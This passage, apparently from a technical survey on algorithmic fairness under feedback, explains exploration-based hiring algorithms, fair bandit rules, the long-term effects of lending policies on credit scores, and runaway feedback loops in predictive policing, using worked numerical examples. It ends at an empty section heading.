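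| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviews that end in a hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The supervised algorithm would have interviewed about 100 of them, and the recruiters interviewed about 210. The exploring algorithm would have interviewed about 550, though it had no instruction to increase diversity. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from its data, Black and Hispanic applicants made up 14% of its interviews, still above the recruiters' share. A supervised algorithm with a quota to match the make-up of the applicant pool had an estimated hiring rate of only about 10%. The researchers think this is because the quota forced it to take minority applicants at a steady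 rate, whether or not strong ones had applied that week.

The gain in diversity came mostly from the bonus. Over the 16 months, the researchers saw no evidence that either algorithm was learning, which they attributed to the short period and small sample. To test learning, they simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants. The exploring algorithm detected the rise much sooner because it was already selecting some Black applicants for interviews, while the supervised algorithm caught up slowly. When they simulated a fall in quality, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced the number of minority applicants it picked. Exploration therefore gives the employer a reason to find out how good a group's members are, but doesn't guarantee the group any share of interviews.

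### What nobody saw about the rejected

The estimated hiring rates in the table depend on people the company never interviewed. An algorithm may pick an applicant whom the recruiters turned down, and the company has no record of how that interview would have gone. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have it too, and their applicants' scores also change.

Li, Raymond and Bergman use three methods to get around this problem. One looks only at applicants who were interviewed. Those with high algorithm scores were hired more often, while a model of the recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to who got hired. This comparison leaves out the other 95% of applicants, whom recruiters may have been right to reject.

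Another method, which produced the 27% and 32%, gives extra weight to interviewed applicants who resemble the ones the algorithm would pick. It is valid if recruiters didn't act on anything missing from the data. That is fairly plausible here, since recruiters never met the applicants and saw largely the same information that the data contain. The researchers checked this by comparing recruiters, because the company assigned applicants to them at random and some were much stricter than others. If recruiters had been spotting quality that the data missed, the stricter ones should have chosen better people, but they didn't.

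The remaining method uses the same random assignment to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Of the borderline applicants in the upper half of the exploring algorithm's scores, 8.5% were hired, against 6.3% in the lower half. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. This method assumes the least about hidden information, and its evidence for better hiring is much weaker than the table suggests.

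Missing outcomes also distort learning. Suppose the exploring algorithm picks 50 theatre graduates, but the recruiters interviewed only five of them, so it can learn only from those five. If they were better than the rest in ways the data don't show, the algorithm will overrate theatre graduates and pick more of them. Only a live trial that interviewed the people the algorithm chose would settle this. Even then, "quality" would mean getting past the company's managers, whose judgement may be biased. The researchers had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired.

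### Never favour a worse arm

Fair-bandit research usually adds a rule that the learner must follow in every round. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) bases its rule on merit. Each arm is a group, and in each round one member of each group applies with their own context. The learner may give one applicant a higher chance of selection than another only if the first applicant's expected reward is higher. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowance for error, the learner must follow this rule for every pair of applicants in all rounds. This includes the rounds when it is still learning, so it cannot favour anyone because of misleading early results.

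Their algorithm for the case without contexts keeps a confidence interval for each arm and gives arms the same chance of being picked if their intervals overlap, either directly or through a chain of other arms' intervals. If A's interval is 0.50 to 0.70, B's is 0.40 to 0.55 and C's is 0.30 to 0.45, then A is clearly better than C. But the algorithm can't favour A over B, or B over C, so it must give all three the same chance. Once C's interval no longer overlaps the chain that contains the best arm, the algorithm drops C and never tries it again.

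This fairness slows learning. With k arms, regret over T rounds is on the order of √(k³T), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the guarantee is useful only when T is well above k³. For an ordinary bandit algorithm, the threshold is on the order of k. With ten arms, the fair algorithm needs 1,000 rounds and the ordinary one needs 10, ignoring constants. Joseph and colleagues prove that no algorithm obeying the rule can avoid the k³ dependence. In their hard case, neighbouring arms differ by about 1/(3k) in average reward, so telling them apart takes on the order of k² observations of each arm. Until then the learner must choose all k arms equally often, which takes on the order of k³ rounds. With contexts, the slowdown depends on how rewards relate to them. It is moderate if rewards are a weighted sum of the features, but can be exponential in the number of features if an applicant succeeds only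 by meeting every condition in an unknown set.

An employer or landlord who makes only a few choices has no reason to accept this loss. Kannan, Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents*, ask how much a platform such as Airbnb would have to pay its users to follow the rule. If the platform sees everything the users see, the total payment grows with the square root of T. A regulator who sees only which group each user chose can always change the user's mind with a payment of 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1, but can't tell when a smaller payment would do. With three or more groups and no contexts, perfect fairness then requires total payments proportional to T. If the regulator tolerates on the order of k² unfair rounds, total payments again grow with the square root of T. With contexts, even this tolerance isn't enough, and either the payments or the number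 of unfair rounds must grow in proportion to T.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, make the merit rule stricter by requiring it to hold for every context that could occur, including ones that haven't. They assume contexts come independently from a fixed distribution. For linear rewards, the stricter rule raises the best achievable regret from order log T to order log² T, or from about 14 to 190 at a million rounds, ignoring constants. They also show that someone who tampers with a small, nearly constant amount of reward data can cause unfair decisions in a constant fraction of rounds without changing the order of regret. Shutting out one of two equally good arms adds no regret, so a company that monitors only its regret won't notice.

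### A minimum share

*Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2019) guarantees each arm a minimum selection probability v in every round, whatever the arm's merit. Contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which the learner knows in the basic version. The minimum applies before the context appears. Once the context is known, an arm's probability may be lower, even zero, provided its average over contexts is at least v.

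With M contexts and K arms, regret is on the order of √(TMK ln K) relative to the best fixed policy that also respects the minimum. Rewards may depend on the whole history, so the guarantee still holds when conditions change. However, it bounds ordinary regret and not policy regret.

The minimum doesn't reduce performance if each arm is the best choice often enough. In one simulation, each of two arms was better in one of two equally common contexts, and no permitted minimum reduced performance. When one context came up only 10% of the time, performance fell once the minimum, v, exceeded 10%. If one arm is better in both contexts, any minimum reduces performance.

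Other recent papers define fairness differently. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) covers choosing several arms at once, as when a manager assembles a team. It selects each arm with probability proportional to its merit, measured by the arm's contribution to the team. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) uses an objective that penalizes low selection probabilities for the best arm. With k arms and T rounds, a fairness level q above 1 raises average regret from √(k/T) to √(k^q/T), so with ten arms and q = 2 the learner needs ten times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out that minimum-share rules protect arms but don't ensure fair treatment of individuals with different characteristics. None of these papers models selection as improving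 an arm.

### When the job builds the skill

People often learn by working, which breaks the standard bandit assumption that choosing an option doesn't change its rewards. Suppose two workers apply for every job. Worker A produces 0.6 units per job and doesn't change. Worker B produces 0.4 in the first job and 0.05 more in each later one, up to 0.9. An employer who always hires B is behind for eight jobs and level after nine. After 100 jobs, B has produced about 87 units, and A would have produced 60. If the As mostly come from one group and the Bs from another, hiring B also closes the disparity between the groups.

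The merit rule compares what A and B would produce today, so it forbids favouring B for the first five jobs. Its effect depends on how much the employer knows. An employer with no data must hire A and B equally often until their confidence intervals separate. With a gap of 0.2 and a 5% allowance for error, the algorithm of Joseph and colleagues needs more than 900 observations of each. This delay protects B, who overtakes A after five jobs. But an employer that already knows A produces 0.6 and B 0.4 can hire A every time without breaking the rule, and B then stays at 0.4.

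Kannan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit. Their rule doesn't address inequities "outside the model", such as past injustice that lowers a group's expected payoff. Komiyama and Noda note that if workers decide whether to acquire skills, underestimation discourages the minority from doing so and makes the inequality worse.

A minimum share does more for B because it applies no matter how sure the employer is. At v = 10%, B gets five jobs in about 50 rounds and overtakes A. If B's output also falls by 0.01 in every round without a job, B gains an average of 0.005 per round but loses 0.009, so B never catches up. The minimum has to exceed one in six for B to improve at all. Under the proportional rule, B would start with 40% of the jobs, which is enough to improve, but a worker at 0.1 competing with one at 0.9 would get 10% and stay behind. The right share depends on how fast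 people gain and lose skill, and none of these models includes those rates.

The minimum can also fail because of the contexts. If the context is the type of task, the employer can comply while giving B only routine tasks that teach nothing. If hiring changes how often each context occurs, the arm may get less than its promised share. Suppose an algorithm meets a 30% minimum by choosing an arm 60% of the time in one of two equally common contexts and never in the other. If the first context shrinks to 10% of cases, the arm's share falls to 6%.

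*Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward* (2022) instead drops the assumption and lets an arm's reward grow each time the learner chooses it. Its algorithm tries every arm twice to measure how fast each one improves. It then estimates the total reward each arm would have produced if chosen as often as the most-used arm, assuming the arm kept improving at its current rate. In the example, the algorithm first prefers A. After ten jobs A has produced 6.0, while the estimate for B over ten jobs is 6.25, so the algorithm switches to B and stays there. But two jobs are enough to measure B's rate of improvement only if output has no random variation. With real workers, the difference between a first job and a second is mostly luck, so an employer would have to hire B many times to measure how fast B learns.

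## Lending, where each decision moves a credit score

A loan can raise a borrower's credit score, but a default lowers it and makes the next loan harder to get. The two-group example in the opening section left out this drop, since its low scorers either improved after a loan or stayed where they were. Because real borrowers sometimes default, lending more to the lower-scoring group can widen the gap between groups instead of closing it.

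### One round of loans

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model in which this can happen. A bank sees an applicant's score x and approves or refuses a loan. An approved applicant repays with probability ρ(x), which is higher for higher scores. On average, the loan then has these effects:

bank's profit = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

change in score = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

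Here u₊ and c₊ are the gains from a repaid loan, and u₋ and c₋, both negative, are the losses from a default. Refused applicants keep the same score on average. The model covers only one round because Liu and colleagues think economic conditions may outweigh the effect of lending over longer periods.

In the simulations, a repaid loan raises the score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. In one version, a default also costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so the bank breaks even on applicants who repay 80% of the time. An applicant's score stays the same on average at a repayment rate ρ of two-thirds, where 75ρ = 150(1 − ρ). Applicants between two-thirds and 80% would raise their scores on average if they got a loan, but the bank would lose money on them. Below two-thirds, a loan lowers the score on average, but a bank that maximizes profit never lends to these people,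 so it never lowers a group's average score.

The outcome curve plots the average change in a group's scores against the share of the group that the bank approves, highest scorers first. For example, group A might divide into fifths with repayment rates of 90%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 20%.

| Share of group A approved | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate of the last fifth approved | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
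| Average change in group A's score | +10.5 | +12 | +9 | −3 | −24 |

A bank that maximizes profit approves only the top 20% of Group A. The group's average credit score would rise more if the bank approved between 20% and 50%. Between 50% and 75%, the average still rises, but by less than it would at 20%, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Above 75%, the average falls, which they call active harm.

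Fairness rules move the bank along this curve. Equal approval rates require it to approve the same share of each group, while equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Suppose group A makes up 18% of applicants and group B the other 82%. In group B, four in five people have a 90% chance of repaying, and the rest have a 50% chance. If a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4, the most profitable way to satisfy each rule is as follows.

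| Lending rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Average change in A | Average change in B | Profit per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20% | 80% | +10.5 | +42 | 34.6 |
| Equal opportunity | 60% | 72% | +9 | +38 | 25.8 |
| Equal approval rates | 80% | 80% | −3 | +42 | 22.0 |

Equal approval rates harm group A because it is small. When the bank raises the shared rate from 60% to 80%, it loses 2 on each extra loan in group A and earns 0.5 on each extra loan in group B. Since B has more than four times as many people, the bank's total profit still rises. If the groups were the same size, the bank would raise the rate no further than 40%, which is the best rate for group A.

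The gap grows under every rule, by about 32 points under profit only, 29 under equal opportunity and 45 under equal approval rates. It grows slightly less under equal opportunity than under profit only, but only because the bank lends less to group B. Group A's average rises less than it would have under profit only.

Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, choosing the approval rate that raises group A's average score the most, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would approve 40% of group A. It would lose 1.8 in profit per 100 applicants, compared with 8.8 under equal opportunity, and group A's average score would rise more. However, the bank would have to know how much a loan changes a score.

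The researchers tested the model on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores of white and Black consumers from 2003, on a scale of 300 to 850. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score. The effects of equal opportunity and of maximizing profit alone were similar to each other, and neither lowered the average. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank was so cautious that no rule lowered the average.

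They also prove that no rule is best for the disadvantaged group in every case. Equal opportunity can even give the group fewer loans than the profit-only rule would. This happens when the group's reliable borrowers are concentrated at the top of its scores, so the bank already approves a larger share of them than of the other group's. But if the bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends the group too little, and fairness rules are more likely to help.

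### A hundred rounds

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) simulated the same kind of lending over many rounds. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the simulation. Two groups start with different credit scores, and a bank sets score thresholds based on its past loans and their outcomes. Repayment raises a borrower's score, default lowers it, and the same people can apply again. One version of the bank maximizes profit, and another maximizes profit while meeting equal opportunity at every step.

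Over 100 steps, the equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximizing bank did. More of the group's loans ended in default, so its scores fell further and the gap between the groups became wider than under the profit-maximizing bank. But the group also received many more loans. Srinivasan points out that whether the group was worse off depends on whether loans or credit scores better measure its welfare. A score matters mostly because it gives access to credit, so someone who got three loans and then a lower score isn't obviously worse off than someone who never got a loan.

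Although the simulated world is an MDP, both versions of the bank are myopic. They set thresholds for the current step without planning for the scores they will face later. The result therefore shows what a step-by-step fairness rule can do in a world with feedback. A bank that planned ahead under the same rule might have chosen different thresholds.

The simulation also showed that equal opportunity at every step does not guarantee equal opportunity overall. Suppose the bank approves 50% of reliable borrowers in both groups in the first year and 90% in both groups in the second. If group 1 has 100 reliable applicants in the first year and 900 in the second, the bank approves 860 of the 1,000. If group 2 has 900 and then 100, the bank approves only 540. Changes in credit scores produce this kind of shift in the number of reliable borrowers in each group. In a 2024 survey of the field, *Long-Term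 Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues similarly report that off-the-shelf fairness methods may fail to achieve long-term fairness.

### Repayment the lender never sees

A bank can check equal opportunity only if it knows who would have repaid, but it never learns this about the people it refuses, a problem called selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models both these missing outcomes and changing scores. It uses an MDP in which the state is the applicant's features and group, and the lender maximizes its total reward while keeping the disparity between groups below a limit in every round.

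Equal-opportunity disparity is always zero when measured only among approved applicants. Suppose that 100 people in each group would repay, and the lender approves 80 of them in group A and 20 in group B. The true disparity is 0.60. But among approved applicants who repaid, the approval rate is 100% in both groups, whatever the lender does. An algorithm that penalizes the measured disparity therefore always applies a penalty of zero.

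The lender could instead predict whether each refused applicant would have repaid, and treat the prediction as the outcome. This can make the measured disparity too large or too small. Suppose a group has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay, and the lender approves 30 people, including 20 of those 50. The true approval rate among reliable borrowers is 40%. The other 30 reliable borrowers are among the 70 refused applicants, but the lender predicts that only 5 of the 70 would have repaid. It therefore counts 25 reliable borrowers, 20 of whom it approved, and calculates a rate of 80%. If the lender correctly measures the other group's rate as 80%, it finds no disparity, although the true gap is 40 percentage points.

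Valdrighi and colleagues derive a formula for this error:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − rε/φ)

where r is the share of the group that the lender refuses, ε is the predictor's average error on refused applicants, and φ is the share of the group that the lender counts as able to repay. In the example, r is 0.7, ε is −25/70 and φ is 0.25, so the measured rate is twice the true one. The lender's own policy sets r. A learning algorithm can therefore reduce the measured disparity by refusing more people about whom the predictor is too pessimistic, without reducing the true disparity at all.

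### How SELLF corrects for missing outcomes

The SELLF algorithm (short for "selective labels in long-term fairness") tries to keep the true disparity within a limit by keeping the measured disparity and the possible prediction error each below half of that limit, or below a smaller fraction of it for equal opportunity.

SELLF can't observe its errors on refused applicants, so it estimates them from approved ones and gives extra weight to the types it mostly refuses, much as Li, Raymond and Bergman did with interviewed job applicants. With only the current policy's approvals, the weights could become very large. If the lender approves a type 10% of the time, it refuses nine people for each one it approves. SELLF therefore also uses approvals from earlier versions of the policy. If those versions approved this type 50% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one version approves is 1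 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 64%. The ratio of current refusals to approvals by any version is then 90% / 64%, or about 1.4 instead of 9. SELLF then adjusts for the group's overall rates.

SELLF builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method for learning in MDPs. It adds one penalty when the measured disparity is too high and another when the weights are large. The second penalty encourages the lender to keep approving some applicants of every type, even those it would otherwise refuse. This is exploration, like LinUCB's bonus for uncertain articles, but it helps measure disparity accurately as well as find better actions.

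In the lending simulation, applicants have a score from 1 to 10, which rises by one after repayment, falls by one after default, and doesn't change after a refusal. A repaid loan earns the lender 0.2 and a default loses 0.8, so the lender again breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. The researchers trained each algorithm for 500,000 steps with a disparity limit of 0.05, then ran it for 10,000 more. They compared SELLF with plain PPO and with three algorithms that are designed to limit disparity but get repayment data only for approved applicants. The table leaves out the 1,000 that every lender started with.

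| Algorithm | Average disparity | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, maximizing reward only | 0.38 | 625 |
| Three fairness algorithms without SELLF's correction | 0.30 to 0.41 | 627 to 630 |
| A fairness algorithm that sees every outcome | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |
| SELLF, refusing anyone with under a 25% chance of approval | 0.05 | 326 |

The three uncorrected algorithms behaved almost exactly like PPO because the disparity they were designed to reduce always measures as zero. SELLF achieved a low disparity (0.03 in the paper's results table, 0.05 in its text) but earned 61% less than PPO. It earned more than the algorithm with full information, which the researchers attribute to SELLF's higher approval rate.

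The right amount of exploration is hard to choose. In a separate test of the same simulation, where disparity was based on how often decisions matched applicants' ability to repay, a moderate weights penalty gave the lowest disparity. Doubling the penalty made the lender approve too many people and gave the highest disparity of any setting tried.

The 0.03 in the table means that reliable borrowers in both groups had almost the same chance of a loan, not that the groups became equally able to repay. The researchers looked at differences in ability in another simulation, where a school chooses students for a preparatory course and the disparity is the gap between the groups' exam pass rates. SELLF reduced that gap to 0.12, compared with 0.15 for PPO, and no algorithm reached the limit of 0.05. Students' starting points and how their abilities changed over time mattered more than the school's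 decisions. In this simulation, at least, the long-run gap between groups was much harder to close than the gap in access.

### Letting the population depend on the model

An MDP needs a rule for how each person's state changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) omits this rule and treats the whole population as a function of the model in use. If a bank deploys a model with parameters θ, the population becomes D(θ), and the bank should judge the model by its errors on D(θ), not on the data used to train it. In the paper's motivating example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

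The usual response to a changing population is to retrain the model on new data. The paper's biased-coin example, applied to lending, shows the result. Suppose one type of borrower would repay 70% of the time and another 30% if the bank's predictions had no effect. Through interest rates, the predictions shift these rates away from 50% by a fifth of the distance between the prediction and 50%. If the bank predicts 70% and 30%, the actual rates are 74% and 26%. It retrains and predicts 74% and 26%, and the rates become 74.8% and 25.2%. Repeated retraining converges on 75% and 25%, where the predictions match the actual rates. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

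A model can be stable without having the smallest errors. In this example, the bank would make smaller errors, measured by the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, if it predicted 83% and 17%. The actual rates would then be 77% and 23%. These predictions are deliberately too extreme, but they make borrowers' behaviour more certain and so easier to predict. The paper calls this model performatively optimal, where "optimal" refers only to prediction errors. If the two types are two groups of people, the gap in repayment is 40 points when predictions have no effect, 50 points with the stable model and 53 points with the optimal one.

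Retraining converges, and the stable and optimal models are close together, if the population doesn't react too strongly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining can alternate between models forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which everyone's outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so each retrained model is completely wrong about the population that results from using it.

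The approach assumes that a given model produces the same population whenever the bank deploys it. The lender in the opening section breaks this assumption, because approving everyone changes group B's share of high scorers round after round. One could still apply the approach by waiting until the population settles.

Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem of this kind can be turned into a contextual bandit or reinforcement learning problem. For example, each arm could be a complete lending rule, and its reward could be the profit from the population the rule eventually produces. The standard bandit assumption then holds, because an arm's reward does not depend on the rules the bank tried before. Arora and colleagues' method of holding each action for a long block works for the same reason. But if defaults take 18 to 24 months to show up, trying ten lending rules one after another would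 take 15 to 20 years, and longer if scores settle slowly.

### When a fairer policy costs the lender less

Lenders usually compare profit and fairness on existing data, where more of one tends to mean less of the other. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask whether this trade-off survives once loans have changed people's scores. For each weight on fairness, from 0 (only the lender's losses matter) to 1 (only fairness matters), they find the policy that is best on current data, then evaluate it on the population it would create. A policy with a higher weight beats one with a lower weight if it is better for the lender or for fairness and no worse for the other.

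Whether a lender gains from approving more people depends on applicants near its break-even point. Suppose again that a repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default loses 0.8, so the break-even repayment rate is 80%. A loan to an applicant at exactly 80% earns the lender nothing on average today. If the applicant repays and their repayment rate rises to 90%, the lender will earn 0.1 on average from their next loan. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and earns nothing. Approving them is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 in the next round, while refusing them is worth nothing. Under the paper's assumptions, a lender that counts only its profits and losses on loans gains from approving slightly more people whenever repayment makes borrowers more reliable.

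The paper compares policies only on the population that results and leaves out the lender's losses on the first round of loans. Including those losses reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it. If a repaid loan raises the repayment rate by 10 points, an applicant with a 78% repayment rate costs the lender 0.02 in the first round and earns it about 0.06 in the next. An applicant with a 70% rate costs 0.10 in the first round and earns nothing in the next. If both rounds count equally, the lender should approve people with a repayment rate of about 76% or more.

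The definition of fairness also matters. Under a rule the paper names after the philosopher John Rawls, the lender tries to help the worse-off group, here by refusing fewer of its applicants. As the weight on fairness rises, the lender never approves fewer people from either group, and a small positive weight is always better than none if the break-even condition holds. Under an egalitarian rule, the lender tries to make the groups' refusal rates equal, which it can also do by refusing more people from the better-off group. That means giving up profitable loans, so the gain from the worse-off group has to exceed this loss.

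The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants based on the credit data that Liu and colleagues used. Black applicants made up 12% of the population. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. Repayment raised a score by 75 points, default lowered it by 150 and refusal lowered it by 50. Under the Rawlsian rule, lowering the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580, while keeping the threshold for white applicants the same, left the lender better off than giving fairness no weight. Under the egalitarian rule, the threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness. When the researchers varied the points gained from repayment between 37.5 and 150, larger gains justified lower thresholds for Black applicants.

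A lender can also gain because its applicants become less likely to repay, if it counts errors, including refusing someone who would have repaid, instead of profits. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, so the lender is wrong half the time whether it approves or refuses. Repayment leaves the applicant's chance at 50%, but default lowers it to 10%. If the lender approves them today, there is a 50% chance that they will be at 10% next time, when the lender will refuse them and be wrong only 10% of the time. The expected error rate in the next round is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30%, compared with 50% if the lender had refused the first loan.

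Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme version in which credit scores could never rise. As the lender put more weight on fairness, it approved more Black applicants, and their average ability to repay fell. Small weights improved the lender's accuracy, but no weight benefited a lender that counted only profits and losses on loans. A bank that judges its credit model by accuracy could therefore think the model is improving while its lending harms borrowers, and could even cite the higher approval rate as a gain in fairness.

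### What it costs to learn the dynamics

A lender that wants to plan must either know in advance how its loans change scores or learn this by making loans it expects to lose money on. These loans can also hurt the borrowers. Under the score changes that Liu and colleagues assume, a trial loan to someone who repays 40% of the time lowers their score by 60 points on average. Valdrighi and colleagues give the starker example of learning about bail by tossing a coin. SELLF's guarantees require that every type of applicant the lender might refuse had some chance of approval under an earlier policy. The version that refuses unlikely applicants breaks this condition but still met the disparity limit in the lending simulation, so the lender may not need to try everyone.

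Requiring fairness during learning can make learning extremely slow. The merit rule for MDPs, which compares actions by their long-run value, comes from *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2017), which has the same title as Reuel and Ma's survey. The best policy satisfies the rule, so the slowdown comes entirely from not knowing that policy at the start.

They use a chain of states to show how much the rule can slow learning. In each state, one action moves the learner a step along the chain and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1. Until the learner has reached the last state, it cannot know whether moving forward is better than going back, so the rule requires it to choose between them by coin toss. It reaches the last state only after an unbroken run of tosses that move it forward, which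 takes about 1,000 rounds on average with ten states and about a million with twenty. A learner that was free to keep moving forward would need 9 and 19 rounds, respectively.

A weaker rule, which forbids favouring an action only if it is substantially worse, makes the learning time grow exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), instead of the number of states. With two actions and ignoring constants, the exponential factor is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, at a discount factor of 0.9, and 2²⁰, or about a million, at 0.95. There is an algorithm that follows this rule and whose learning time is manageable in every other respect. These are worst-case results, and many lending problems will be easier. But they show a conflict between looking far ahead and treating actions fairly while learning, and the lender in the opening section needed to look ahead to close the gap between groups. The rule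 also applies to actions, not groups, so following it doesn't guarantee that such a gap will shrink.

### Assumed and measured score changes

The lending results above come from simulations. Several use real starting scores and repayment rates, but the researchers chose how far each loan moves a score, and that choice can reverse the conclusions. If the penalty for default in the example with groups A and B is halved to 75 points, the bank makes the same decisions, because its profits are unchanged. But group A's average score now rises by 12 points under profit only, 21 under equal opportunity and 18 under equal approval rates. The rule that harmed the group before now raises its average score more than profit only does. SELLF's lending simulation makes the same favourable assumption that a default lowers a borrower's score by no more than a repayment raises it.

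Both papers by Valdrighi and colleagues also assume that someone who moves up to a higher score becomes as likely to repay as people who already had that score. In the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines, but their chance of default stays the same. If real loans raise scores without making people more able to repay, lending more to the disadvantaged group would close the gap in scores but not the gap in ability to repay. The lender would also start losing money on people whose scores had risen.

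A bank that assigns applicants to loan officers at random could measure the first effect with the method Li, Raymond and Bergman used for borderline job applicants. It would compare the credit scores of lenient and strict officers' borderline applicants two years later to estimate the loan's effect. Selective labels are less of a problem here because credit bureaus keep scoring people the bank refused. Bureau records would also show whether applicants paid their other debts on time, which is a better test than the score of whether the loan made anyone more able to repay.

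## Police patrols and district funding, where results depend on past allocations

Police officers record the crimes they come across, so a department collects more records from the districts it patrols. Patrols may also deter crime, which changes the districts themselves. These are the data feedback and population feedback described in the opening section, and researchers have modelled each separately.

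### An urn of crime records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a department with one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer visits one district and finds a crime there with a fixed probability, the district's crime rate. The department wants to give each district a share of visits equal to its share of crime. It doesn't know the crime rates, so it picks a district at random, with probability equal to that district's share of the crimes recorded so far.

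This process is a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every morning the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the crime rate is 20% in A and 40% in B, so the officer should spend two-thirds of days in B. The urn starts with ten balls of each colour. Ignoring luck, its contents then change as follows.

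| Days so far | Red balls (A) | Black balls (B) | Chance of visiting B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 125 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 525 | 40 | 160 | 80% |
| 1,925 | 80 | 640 | 89% |

After 125 days the urn has the right proportions, but it doesn't keep them. B now gets twice as many visits as A, and each visit is twice as likely to produce a record, so four out of five new balls are black. The share of visits to B keeps rising towards 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%.

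With rates that close, though, the runaway is slow. If the urn again starts with ten balls of each colour, the chance of visiting the 11% district reaches 60% after about 37 years of daily visits, and 90% after more than three trillion visits. Over any realistic period, early luck matters more. When the rates are equal, the urn settles at a random proportion whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. With ten of each, the standard deviation of that proportion is 11 percentage points. The department could send 60% of its patrols to one of two identical districts forever, and its records would seem to justify the split.

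The urn sends all patrols to one district sooner when it discards old data. In one set of simulations, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of removal per round, to imitate software that trains on recent data. They used estimates of daily drug crime in Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had derived from public health data, not arrests. One of the two districts had 56.7% of the crime, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all the patrols.

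Crime rates never change in this model, so the standard bandit assumption holds and the runaway comes only from feedback in the data. A bandit that counted each discovered crime as a reward would also end up sending patrols to B every day, and that would be the right choice, because B always gives the higher reward. The urn fails at a different task, measuring the crime rates and dividing patrols in proportion to them. Ensign and colleagues defend proportional patrols by pointing out that a department with exactly enough officers to stop all crime would have to divide them this way, but this argument is weaker for a department with too few officers.

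### Correcting the records

The correction they propose is simple. When the officer finds a crime, the department draws another ball and adds the new record only if this ball has the other colour. If 90% of visits go to A, the department keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B. The chances of adding a ball are then

P(new red ball) = (share of A) × (crime rate of A) × (share of B)

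P(new black ball) = (share of B) × (crime rate of B) × (share of A)

The shares are the same on both lines, so new balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates, whatever the urn contains. In the last row of the table, the officer finds 16 crimes in B for every one in A, but the department keeps only two from B for every one from A. The urn therefore moves back towards the right proportions.

The drawback is that the department discards about five in six of its records at that point. It could instead keep them all and weight each one by the inverse of the probability of a visit, much as SELLF weights approved loan applicants. Neither method works for a district that officers never visit.

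Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial program used by police in Los Angeles and elsewhere, without changing the program. PredPol treats crimes like earthquakes, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted risk of another nearby. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the uncorrected program's predictions swung widely from run to run. With filtered records, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the true proportions.

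The department learns of crimes that residents report wherever the officer is. In the example with rates of 20% and 40%, if reports and discoveries have equal weight, B's share settles at 73%, which is much better than 100% but still above the correct 67%. The calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, which Ensign and colleagues admit is doubtful. If they don't, the correction may fail too.

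### Later tests with real crime data

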